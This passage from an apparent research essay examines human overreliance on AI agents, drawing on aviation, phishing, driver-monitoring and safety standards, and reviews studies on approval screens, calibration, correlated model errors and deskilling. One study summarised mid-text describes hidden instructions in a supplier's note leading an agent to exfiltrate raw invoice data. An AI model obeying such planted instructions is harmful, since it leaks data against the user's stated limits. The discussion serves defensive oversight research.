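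Google began requiring security keys in early 2017. In 2018 it said that nobody had phished the work account of any of its more than 85,000 employees since then. Google reported this itself and had no comparison group, but the way the keys work makes a large effect plausible. The figure is not directly comparable with the training results, because the trials counted people who fell for fake emails and Google counted stolen accounts. Google's employees may still have clicked on phishing links as often as anyone else.

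Keys also protect only the act of signing in. They don't make people harder to deceive, so an employee can still open a harmful attachment, and a clerk at the invoice firm can still pay a forged invoice that arrives by email.

### Web users who click through warnings

People heed many browser warnings, although many security specialists believed they simply ignored them. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million warnings shown in real use. When the browser could not verify a secure connection, Chrome users continued past 70.2% of the warnings and Firefox users past about a third. Firefox users continued past only about a tenth of warnings about phishing and malicious software.

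The browsers differed in more than the design of their warnings. Firefox, for example, normally remembered a user's decision to trust a site, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings. Still, such large differences in how users responded are hard to reconcile with the idea that people ignore all warnings by nature. Google later redesigned Chrome's warning to make the safe choice more prominent, and more people heeded it, although the redesign did little to help them understand the danger.

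That approach transfers poorly to AI approval prompts. A browser maker can steer everyone towards turning back because leaving a suspicious site is nearly always safe. But most of an agent's requests are legitimate, so the clerk needs information to tell the good ones from the bad.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much information helps a reviewer. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

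Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four approval screens to judge six legitimate and six unsafe requests.

| What the approval screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
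| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of reorganising the same facts is less certain, with a plausible range from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. The best screen also took twice as long to use as the simplest. For a clerk with 200 prompts a day, that would mean about 110 minutes of reading instead of 54. A session of twelve requests is too short to test whether anyone would keep that up.

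Hossain and colleagues also tested the tracking software behind the screen without human reviewers. When it blocked suspicious actions automatically, the share of test runs with an unsafe result fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. This test differed from the one with volunteers, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the two approaches differ much as phishing training and security keys do, because the software acts whether or not a person notices the problem.

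### Drivers who stop watching the road

Partly automated cars steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The manual assigns the driver this duty, so when a driver looks away, it is easy to call the failure inattention. Carmakers have added a technical control, a camera that tracks the driver's gaze and triggers an alert when the driver looks away for too long.

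In 2024, two Ford cars using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free driving mode, hit stationary vehicles at about 70 miles per hour and killed three people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on both crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), attributes the San Antonio crash partly to the driver's overreliance on the automation and distraction by the car's display screen. It lists overreliance as a likely factor in the Philadelphia crash too, along with phone use, speeding and impairment from substance use. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

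The investigators also found fault with the camera system. A brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, so a driver could look back down at the display screen without triggering it. The system also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. It measured where the driver's eyes pointed, which is a poor measure of attention.

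The NTSB called for driver monitoring that detects distraction better, federal performance standards for that monitoring, and changes to BlueCruise to curb speeding. Curbing speeding would limit the harm even if the driver stayed distracted. In the Philadelphia crash, the car was travelling at 72 miles per hour in a 45 zone. The NTSB concluded that at the legal speed, the collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash.

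Ford, by contrast, called alcohol impairment a key factor in the crashes, in a statement quoted in CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*. It also noted that the NTSB had found no defect in how BlueCruise functions. Both descriptions can be true, because a system can work as designed and still allow a driver to stop paying attention.

There is less evidence about how many crashes better monitoring would prevent. The NTSB points to stricter tests by European and American safety organisations, and to continuing federal research on whether monitoring eliminates distraction. Good test results would show that a camera detects distraction more reliably, but not that fewer drivers crash. Two crashes cannot settle the question either, because investigators do not study the journeys on which an alert made a driver look up in time. Carmakers also cannot easily check drivers'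 attention with staged hazards, the way airports test screeners by planting items among the bags they inspect.

### How standards order the remedies

Some safety standards avoid the question of whether a problem is human or technical. They rank the remedies instead. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, tells manufacturers to consider three kinds of remedy in order:

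1. a design that is safe in itself
2. protective measures in the device or its manufacture
3. safety information and, where appropriate, training for users

If a nurse could inject a drug into the wrong tube, the manufacturer should first consider connectors that do not fit together, then an alarm, and only then a warning label or a training course. The standard also covers misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour, so a manufacturer cannot ignore a mistake just because the user made it. The EU AI Act's rule for high-risk systems follows a similar order of measures.

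The workplace hierarchy of controls has more levels. Employers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then replace it with something less dangerous, then use engineering controls such as barriers. Administrative controls such as training come next, followed by protective equipment. Governance can still matter at the top level. If the invoice firm's managers decide that the agent will never handle payments above £50,000, and the software enforces that limit, their policy eliminates a hazard.

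NIST dropped the labels "management", "operational" and "technical" from SP 800-53, its catalogue of computer security controls. *Summary of NIST SP 800-53 Revision 4* (Dempsey, Witte and Rike, 2014) describes how the catalogue instead sorts controls by subject into eighteen families. A control may involve policy, supervision, individual action or automated mechanisms. The first control in each family covers the policies and procedures that the others need.

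"Dual authorization" shows why the old labels were awkward. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* also calls it "two-person control". The software blocks a command until two authorised people approve it. The block is technical, but it gives little protection if the second person approves whatever the first approved.

These standards put the burden of proof on the manufacturer or employer, who should look for a design remedy before relying on training, though they do not prove that such a remedy exists for every human failing. The AI frameworks that list overreliance mostly recommend measures without ranking them in this way.

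### Where AI is different

Chapanis knew exactly which mistake he wanted to prevent, which was a pilot using the wrong one of two levers. A security key also has a simple test because it only has to check whether the web address matches. An AI agent's errors are much harder to list in advance. The invoice firm's vendor could add a check for orders already paid, which would prevent the duplicate payment that the clerk missed. But the agent might also misread a discount, apply an expired contract or confuse two suppliers with similar names.

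If software could recognise all these errors, the vendor would use it to correct them before the clerk saw them. The clerk therefore tends to receive the errors that nobody has written a check for. Hossain and colleagues showed that better screens can make those errors easier to find, but their software could compare each action with a stated instruction. Often the firm has no such instruction and relies on a clerk who knows what a normal invoice looks like.

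In 25 of the 270 cases in the 1947 study of instruments, pilots trusted an instrument that was not working properly, which is a close parallel to overreliance. Fitts and Jones wanted research into ways of signalling that an instrument was out of order. Engineers can often detect a loss of power or a jammed needle, but an AI agent that matches the wrong invoice has usually not broken down, so there may be no fault to signal.

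Driver inattention is the closest of the four precedents. Like the clerk, the driver supervises a system that usually works and cannot know in advance what will go wrong. Of the four, it also has the weakest evidence of an engineering solution.

In one respect, though, engineers can achieve more by improving AI than by improving the machines in earlier systems. Fitts (1949) described systems in which independent errors by people and machines combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the machine contributes an error of 10 and the person an error of 50, the total is √(10² + 50²), or about 51, so a perfect machine would reduce it by only 2%, to 50. At the invoice firm, by contrast, halving the agent's errors halves the wrong payments, as long as the clerks stay equally alert.

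The four cases offer little guidance on deskilling. The pilots who raised the wheels had not forgotten how to fly, and a better lever could not have restored a lost skill. When automation threatens pilots' skills, aviation relies on having them practice flying by hand.

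## What would show that a risk is beyond engineering?

Raising the wheels by mistake looked like a training problem until Chapanis changed the levers. The lack of a technical remedy today is therefore weak evidence that none is possible. Anyone who calls a risk "beyond engineering" needs a reason why no safeguard in the product could work, and people usually offer one of five:

- A system cannot warn of a mistake it does not recognise.
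- Some harm appears where the developer has no data.
- Better automation leaves its human supervisor less practised and less alert.
- How much risk to accept is a decision, and no measurement can make it.
- Users or vendors reject the remedies that exist.

### Mistakes the system does not recognise

An AI agent that matches the wrong invoice usually gives no sign of trouble, because whatever led it to the wrong answer also makes that answer look right. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a mathematical version of this problem, in which a detector learns from true statements alone and must eventually decide whether a language model produces any false ones. The paper proves that this is as hard as identifying an unknown language from correct examples alone, which is impossible for most collections of languages.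 A detector that also learns from false statements labelled as false can always succeed eventually, but the proof doesn't limit how long that takes.

The proof therefore supports training a detector on labelled errors as well as correct examples, not on correct examples alone. At the invoice firm, old payments are mostly correct examples, and the labelled errors come from the clerks' corrections. If the clerks stop noticing errors, the vendor may lose the labelled errors it needs for a better detector.

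A system can also give useful warnings without identifying which answers are wrong. It is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A calibrated agent could send low-confidence matches to a clerk and pay the rest.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the calibration of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. The two best models scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer's 0.105, but five of the 15 did worse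 than the honest guesser. Good calibration is evidently possible, although one volunteer is a thin standard of comparison.

Even a perfectly calibrated agent would be wrong on two of every hundred matches it made with 98% confidence, and its confidence would not show which two. Recent models are less well calibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories routinely reported 90–100% confidence but were right far less often. The share of wrong answers given with high confidence depended on the scoring method but was substantial under every method.

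People may also fail to use a good warning. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, so its low confidence was a useful warning. An AI aid raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance.

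A second model could catch the first one's errors, but only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models did so more often, even when different companies had built them. The 60% excludes questions that only one of the two models got wrong, so it isn't the share of errors that a second model would miss. Still, the overlap makes agreement between models weaker evidence than it appears.

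Shared errors also weaken majority voting among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also counted weaker models' answers equally, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

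Buying the second model from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from a different model family shared just as many errors with the judge. The gain from the second stage ranged from 3 points, where its errors overlapped most with the judge's, to 10 points, where they overlapped least. With only six set-ups, this pattern is tentative and needs more testing. A developer would do better to measure how much two checkers' errors overlap than to assume that models from different companies fail differently. Another option is a check that uses other evidence, such as a search of the firm's record of orders already paid.

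Even with these controls, some errors still reach the clerk because the agent is confident and the other checkers make the same mistake. Better models and more varied checks can reduce these errors. Engineering is more limited when a necessary fact is missing from the system, such as a discount that a supplier agreed to by phone. Unless the clerk knows about the call, she can't catch the resulting error any better than the software can.

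### Harm outside the developer's view

The invoice vendor can record which matches the agent proposed and which the clerks approved, but those records do not show whether the clerks could still do the work alone. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that people may perform better with a tool while learning less from the work, and that a test cannot detect this loss of learning if people can use the tool during it.

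A model may also lack the context that makes a request harmful. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of homework. A model that receives a maths problem has no way to know whether a student was supposed to solve it unaided. Answering could deprive that student of practice, even though the same answer might simply save an accountant time.

Other harms spread across organisations. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that hospitals, utilities and public agencies may buy the same system and rely on it in the same way, so that one flaw causes widespread disruption. A customer would not find that danger by checking only its own records.

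Most of these are limits on what the developer knows, and developers and customers can often overcome them by working together. The vendor could build in a monthly exercise in which each clerk matches ten invoices with the agent switched off, and the firm could agree to share the scores. Gan and Gan propose that organisations combine such tests with training records to estimate how much checking ability they have and how long it would last. When a developer cannot get direct data, it can measure a substitute, as OpenAI did for emotional reliance.

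The argument is stronger when it is about who has the power to act. If the firm dismisses its experienced clerks, the vendor may see the scores fall but cannot rehire anyone.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) studied people who supervised automated factories and aircraft. A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the remaining tasks, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

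An operator's two jobs, taking over and watching, are both harder than they look. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and operators need more skill than usual because they take over when something has already gone wrong. Watching requires sustained attention, but Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a source of information where little happened for no more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

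If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, even a rested expert has no good standard for judging those decisions. Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". Early automated plants partly avoided these problems because their supervisors had once run the process by hand. Bainbridge doubted that later generations of supervisors would have the same skills, and the invoice firm's newest clerk is in their position.

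Many of the remedies in Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" are technical, though people often cite the paper as evidence that human failings lie beyond engineering. It recommends automatic alarms, displays of the values a process should have, and automatic shutdown where stopping is safe. Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare abnormalities because people cannot spot them, but noted that someone must then notice when an alarm fails. Other remedies are organisational, such as a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

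Later researchers tested whether the problem grows with the degree of automation, or how much of a task the system takes over. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier analysis of 18 studies in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. With more automation, people tended to perform better and have lighter workloads while the system worked, but to perform worse when it failed. They also tended to understand the situation less well. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Few of the studies involved professionals in realistic settings.

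*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) used data from a nuclear plant study and did not find the lumberjack effect among expert operators in a realistic simulator. Wickens and colleagues reply that the study did not test what happens when automation breaks down, because the failure was a faulty valve and the support system kept working. They add that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that the operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* also reports benefits from automation in a complex control setting, where workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. The effect is well supported in the laboratory, but its size in skilled workplaces is still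 uncertain.

A possible cause is that better automation makes maintaining human skill less worthwhile. Gan and Gan model an organisation that pays to keep its staff in practice as a backup for an automated checker. In their illustration, which uses invented values, the organisation with the weakest checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first breaks down. The organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% while the checker works, but it stops routine practice and detects only 21.5% when the checker first breaks down. Its staff then begin to retrain, and within ten periods the gap between the two organisations narrows to 6 percentage points.

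Even if the staff never recovered during a breakdown, the better checker would still catch more errors overall unless it was out of action for about 19% of the time. That may make it an excellent choice for an organisation that can tolerate a bad week, but the average is the wrong measure for one that cannot, such as a hospital.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better explanations from AI agents will solve the problem, because readers need critical judgement to use an explanation, which heavy use of AI may weaken. This is a reason to expect less from explanations, but not from an automatic shutdown, which works whether or not anyone is paying attention.

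### When checking is worth the effort

Attention can also fall because checking no longer pays. A person gains by checking when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of checking.

Suppose each check takes £1 of the clerk's time, catches 80% of errors, and saves the firm £40 for each error caught. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £40 = £1.60, so she should make it. If the agent improves and is wrong only 1% of the time, a check is worth 32p, which is less than it costs. But on an invoice where a mistake would cost £5,000, a check is still worth £40. A sensible clerk would therefore check only the large invoices once the agent improved.

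The effect on errors is easy to misread in this invented example, where the agent's accuracy rises from 95% to 99% and the clerks cut their checks from 60% of outputs to 10%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are wrong | 5% | 1% |
| Outputs that clerks check | 60% | 10% |
| Errors caught in a check | 80% | 80% |
| Share of errors that slip through | 52% | 92% |
| Uncaught errors as a share of all outputs | 2.6% | 0.92% |

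Before the change, clerks catch 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of errors, so 52% of the 5% get through. Afterwards they catch 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, so 92% of the 1% get through. The clerks now miss a much larger share of errors, but the firm makes about a third as many wrong payments. Whether the change looks like a failure or a success therefore depends on whether someone measures only vigilance or only wrong payments.

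*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that people tend to miss rare errors disproportionately, so the catch rate may fall below 80%. This would hardly matter in the example, because even if clerks caught only half of the errors in the outputs they checked, uncaught errors would rise only from 0.92% to 0.95% of all outputs. A lower catch rate would matter more to a firm that checked every output.

AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described something like this calculation. They adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models the same incentive formally. In the model, better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, so a more accurate system can lead to worse results from the person and the AI together.

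Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, goes further and lets the worker choose how long to check each draft. If the worker knows the true error rate and minimises total cost, the rate of uncaught errors settles at

κ ÷ (c − R),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error, c is the cost of an error that escapes, and R is the cost of repairing one that the worker finds, all in minutes. With values of 5, 600 and 10, the result is about 0.85%. The AI's own error rate does not appear in the formula. Until it drops below 0.85%, a better model saves checking time but lets through just as many errors. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how the chance of finding an error grows with time, and under other assumptions the rate drifts.

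Making the output easier to check is a technical remedy that can work even where more accurate models don't seem to help. Under the formula, if the vendor displayed the order history beside each match and halved the time needed to find an error, the rate of uncaught errors would fall to about 0.42%.

The calculation goes wrong when people misjudge the error rate. If an agent is wrong on one draft in ten and the worker believes it is wrong on one in a hundred, the worker in Lijo's example saves about 12 minutes a task but causes a loss of more than 30 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. When the reviewers' instructions understated the error rate tenfold, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before.

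When the clerk does the checking but someone else bears the consequences of an error, she may also stop checking too early and harm the firm. A bonus for speed has this effect, and the firm can remove the bonus without changing the product.

### Decisions that no measurement makes

Suppose an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. Lijo calculates that the tool is worthwhile only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix, since 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600. He deliberately leaves the reader to decide how much weight to give an error, because a wrong figure in a board memo is more serious than a wrong colour on a slide. Measurement can establish the 600-minute threshold, but someone still has to judge how serious an error is.

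Decisions about skill have the same structure. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation with the best checker must spend about 15% more to be sure of detecting at least half of all errors during any breakdown. Whether that is worth the money depends on who the errors would harm. American regulators made such a choice for nuclear reactor operators, who keep an active licence only if they work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Research can estimate how quickly operators lose their skills, but it can't establish how much loss is acceptable.

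Risks that are usually called technical also require decisions that no experiment can settle. For example, the developers of an automated check for dangerous commands must decide how many harmless commands they are willing to block by mistake. The need for such a decision is a reason for managers, regulators or the public to set the target, but it does not distinguish governance risks from technical ones, and software may still be the best way to meet the target.

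### Remedies that nobody wants to pay for

Some remedies exist, but few people adopt them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because the usual tests reward guessing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one, a model with a one-in-four chance of being right gains a quarter of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by admitting doubt. If the test deducted half a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose an eighth of a point on average.

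Kalai and colleagues want the field to change how its main benchmarks score answers. The change requires no new technique, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But a developer whose model often abstains may fall in the rankings while competitors' models keep guessing. Workers can face similar pressure. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* felt that people who did not use AI tools would fall behind those who did.

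This obstacle would disappear if people wanted the remedy enough, so it is not a technical limit. A customer could demand the remedy in a contract, a regulator could require it, or a benchmark's organisers could change the scoring. By contrast, no contract or law can give the agent information about a phone call that nobody recorded.

A safeguard can still fail because people dislike it. If a screen requires the clerk to enter her own match before she sees the agent's, she may type anything to get past it. An experiment should therefore distinguish a safeguard that fails when people use it as intended from one they evade. In the second case, designers may be able to find a version people will tolerate.

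### Safety as a property of the whole system

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson rejects an assumption behind the arguments so far, that one can separate the product from the people around it. In her view, safety emerges from how the parts of a whole system interact, so an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. The idea goes back at least to a 1975 paper, quoted by Bainbridge, in which Bibby and colleagues observed that even highly automated systems such as power networks need people to supervise, maintain and improve them, and so remain systems of people and machines.

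Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI. A phishing email may look exactly like a legitimate one, because the malicious part is the website it links to. A model that never sees the website cannot reliably refuse to write the email, so they recommend defences elsewhere, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. These are also technical controls, so engineers may still be able to address a risk that the model itself cannot.

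Their essay is mainly about misuse and explicitly excludes overreliance, where they say studying models makes sense because it matters how often a model gives wrong answers. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, adds that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements do not help anyone choose between them.

On this view, no risk is technical or organisational by nature. Calling a risk "beyond engineering" can mean at most that, in a given workplace, changing the product reduces the harm less than changing the work around it. This claim is narrower than the usual one, but an experiment can test it.

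### Tests for the three cases

Showing that a risk is beyond engineering requires several well-designed safeguards to fail in experiments large enough to have detected an improvement, and preferably a reason to expect the next one to fail too. One failed product is not enough, and neither is an error that remains after a product succeeds.

To test whether overreliance is beyond engineering, researchers should give people a mix of right and wrong outputs, including confident errors and errors that other models share. Participants must have access to the facts they need to spot the errors. If different screens, warnings and checking aids don't reduce the number of wrong outputs people accept, or reduce it only by making them reject right ones, there is a strong case for a limit on what engineering can do.

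To test for deskilling, researchers would measure how well people work without the AI, before they start using it and again months later. They would compare groups that use differently designed products for the same work, and include a group that works without AI. If people lose as much skill under every design, and only those who regularly do the work themselves keep it, engineers cannot preserve the skill while the AI does the work. Software could still schedule practice, but the employer would have to pay for the hours.

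A test of oversight fatigue has to plant errors late in long sessions of ordinary work, using errors that a fresh reviewer would usually catch. Designers may improve the approval screen or send reviewers fewer requests. Sending fewer requests leaves some actions unreviewed, so the test must also count the harm those actions cause. The risk would be beyond engineering if reviewers missed more errors as the session went on, whatever the screen displayed, and if every attempt to send them fewer requests let through as much harm as it prevented.

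## Can product design and model training reduce overreliance?

Product design can reduce overreliance, and a few designs do so without making people reject more correct answers. But in most experiments, people still accepted more than a third of the wrong answers, and some popular remedies did nothing or backfired. The evidence on model training is less direct. Experiments with flattering chatbots suggest that a less flattering model would help, but the researchers changed the chatbots' instructions, not their training.

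### Counting both kinds of mistake

Researchers usually report how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Suppose the invoice firm's vendor tests three screens, each on 20 incorrect matches and 80 correct ones.

| Screen (invented figures) | Wrong matches accepted | Right matches rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 |
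| With a stern warning | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 30 |
| With the order history beside the match | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 10 |

The order history has helped clerks tell right matches from wrong ones, whereas the warning has made them more suspicious of every match. If the vendor counts only the wrong matches that clerks accept, the warning will look as good as the order history.

The total number of mistakes can also be misleading. The warning leads to nearly twice as many mistakes as the plain screen because it adds 20 needless rejections while preventing six wrong payments. The firm still saves money if a wrong payment costs more than about 3.3 times as much as a needless rejection.

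Agreement with the AI is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because a clerk who has already found the right match will agree with the agent without relying on it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, deal with this by asking each question twice, before and after the advice, and counting only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. They then calculate

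appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed.

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice at the same rate, but a high ratio is not always good. Someone who follows 10% of good advice and 1% of bad advice has a ratio of 10 but ignores 90% of the good advice, so interpreting the ratio requires both rates.

When the answer is a number, people can follow advice partway, so researchers measure reliance with the weight of advice. This is the distance a person moves from their first guess, divided by the distance between that guess and the advice. Someone who first guesses 400, hears 600 and settles on 550 has a weight of 150 ÷ 200, or 0.75.

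### Making people answer first, or wait

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts quick acceptance and prompts people to think for themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but it misidentified that ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after answering on their own, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

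When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people accepted its choice 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time if they used a forcing design. The three forcing designs worked about equally well. On the same questions, people picked the right ingredient 49% of the time with no AI, 27% with a forcing design, and 8% when they saw the suggestion immediately. Forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy.

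Newer experiments are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to work out what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

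People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted the most. The difference between those two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but neither group differed reliably from the control group. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of question matters than that asking a question helps.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a 373-participant experiment in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk. Some research finds that forcing can worsen automation bias, according to *Who Does What?* (2026).

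The results may be mixed because a forced first answer helps only people who know enough to form a good one. In the meal experiment, people without AI did far better than the 10% they would have scored by guessing. Bo and colleagues used harder questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, and only 36% of these first answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People who then received ordinary AI advice still switched to it in 56% of cases where it was wrong. At the invoice firm, a clerk with ten years' experience might gain from recording her own match first, while the newest clerk would have little to compare with the agent's answer.

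### Explanations and sources

An explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit, and some people also saw its route highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

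The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, because following a marked route takes much less effort than searching for one. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow and did not help. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people tried that version.

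A language model's explanation usually supports its answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with replies from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Each reply included an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

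| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more of both. With links, people relied on the answers more appropriately, accepting more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links reversed most of this drop in overreliance.

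Getting people to read the sources may not be the main way links help, since 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Some participants wrote that they distrusted answers without links. That habit could mislead them if a model cited respectable sources for a false answer. The sources in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

The best design also depends on how often the assistant is right. In the experiment, people answered correctly about 53% of the time with links alone and 48% with explanations alone. If the assistant had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, explanations would have led to more correct answers than links (72% versus 69%), despite causing more overreliance. A developer who cares only about how often people answer correctly may therefore choose the design that makes them worse at catching errors.

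Some explanations contained contradictions that revealed the error. For example, when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the assistant said yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally in only three of the explanations, so other differences between the questions could account for part of the gap.

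Kim and colleagues suggest that products could highlight contradictions in a model's explanations. If a developer trained the model to write more consistent explanations without correcting its answers, users would lose a useful warning sign.

### Telling people when to doubt the answer

The simplest warning is a fixed disclaimer. Bo and colleagues compared one with two more elaborate designs in a study of 400 participants that included LSAT questions. One design highlighted the words for which the model's uncertainty was highest. The other gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer it supported.

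| Form of the advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three designs reduced overreliance, but only the disclaimer improved the ratio by more than chance would easily explain. The other two also seem to have made people warier of good advice, though the drop in how often people followed it could be due to chance.

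The evidence that the disclaimer works is fragile. It rests on two LSAT questions, and the disclaimer did not improve the ratio in a second task, estimating how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Each participant also saw the advice only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes, as a clerk with 200 prompts a day probably would.

More detailed displays of an AI's uncertainty can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The other groups saw uncertainty shown as a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

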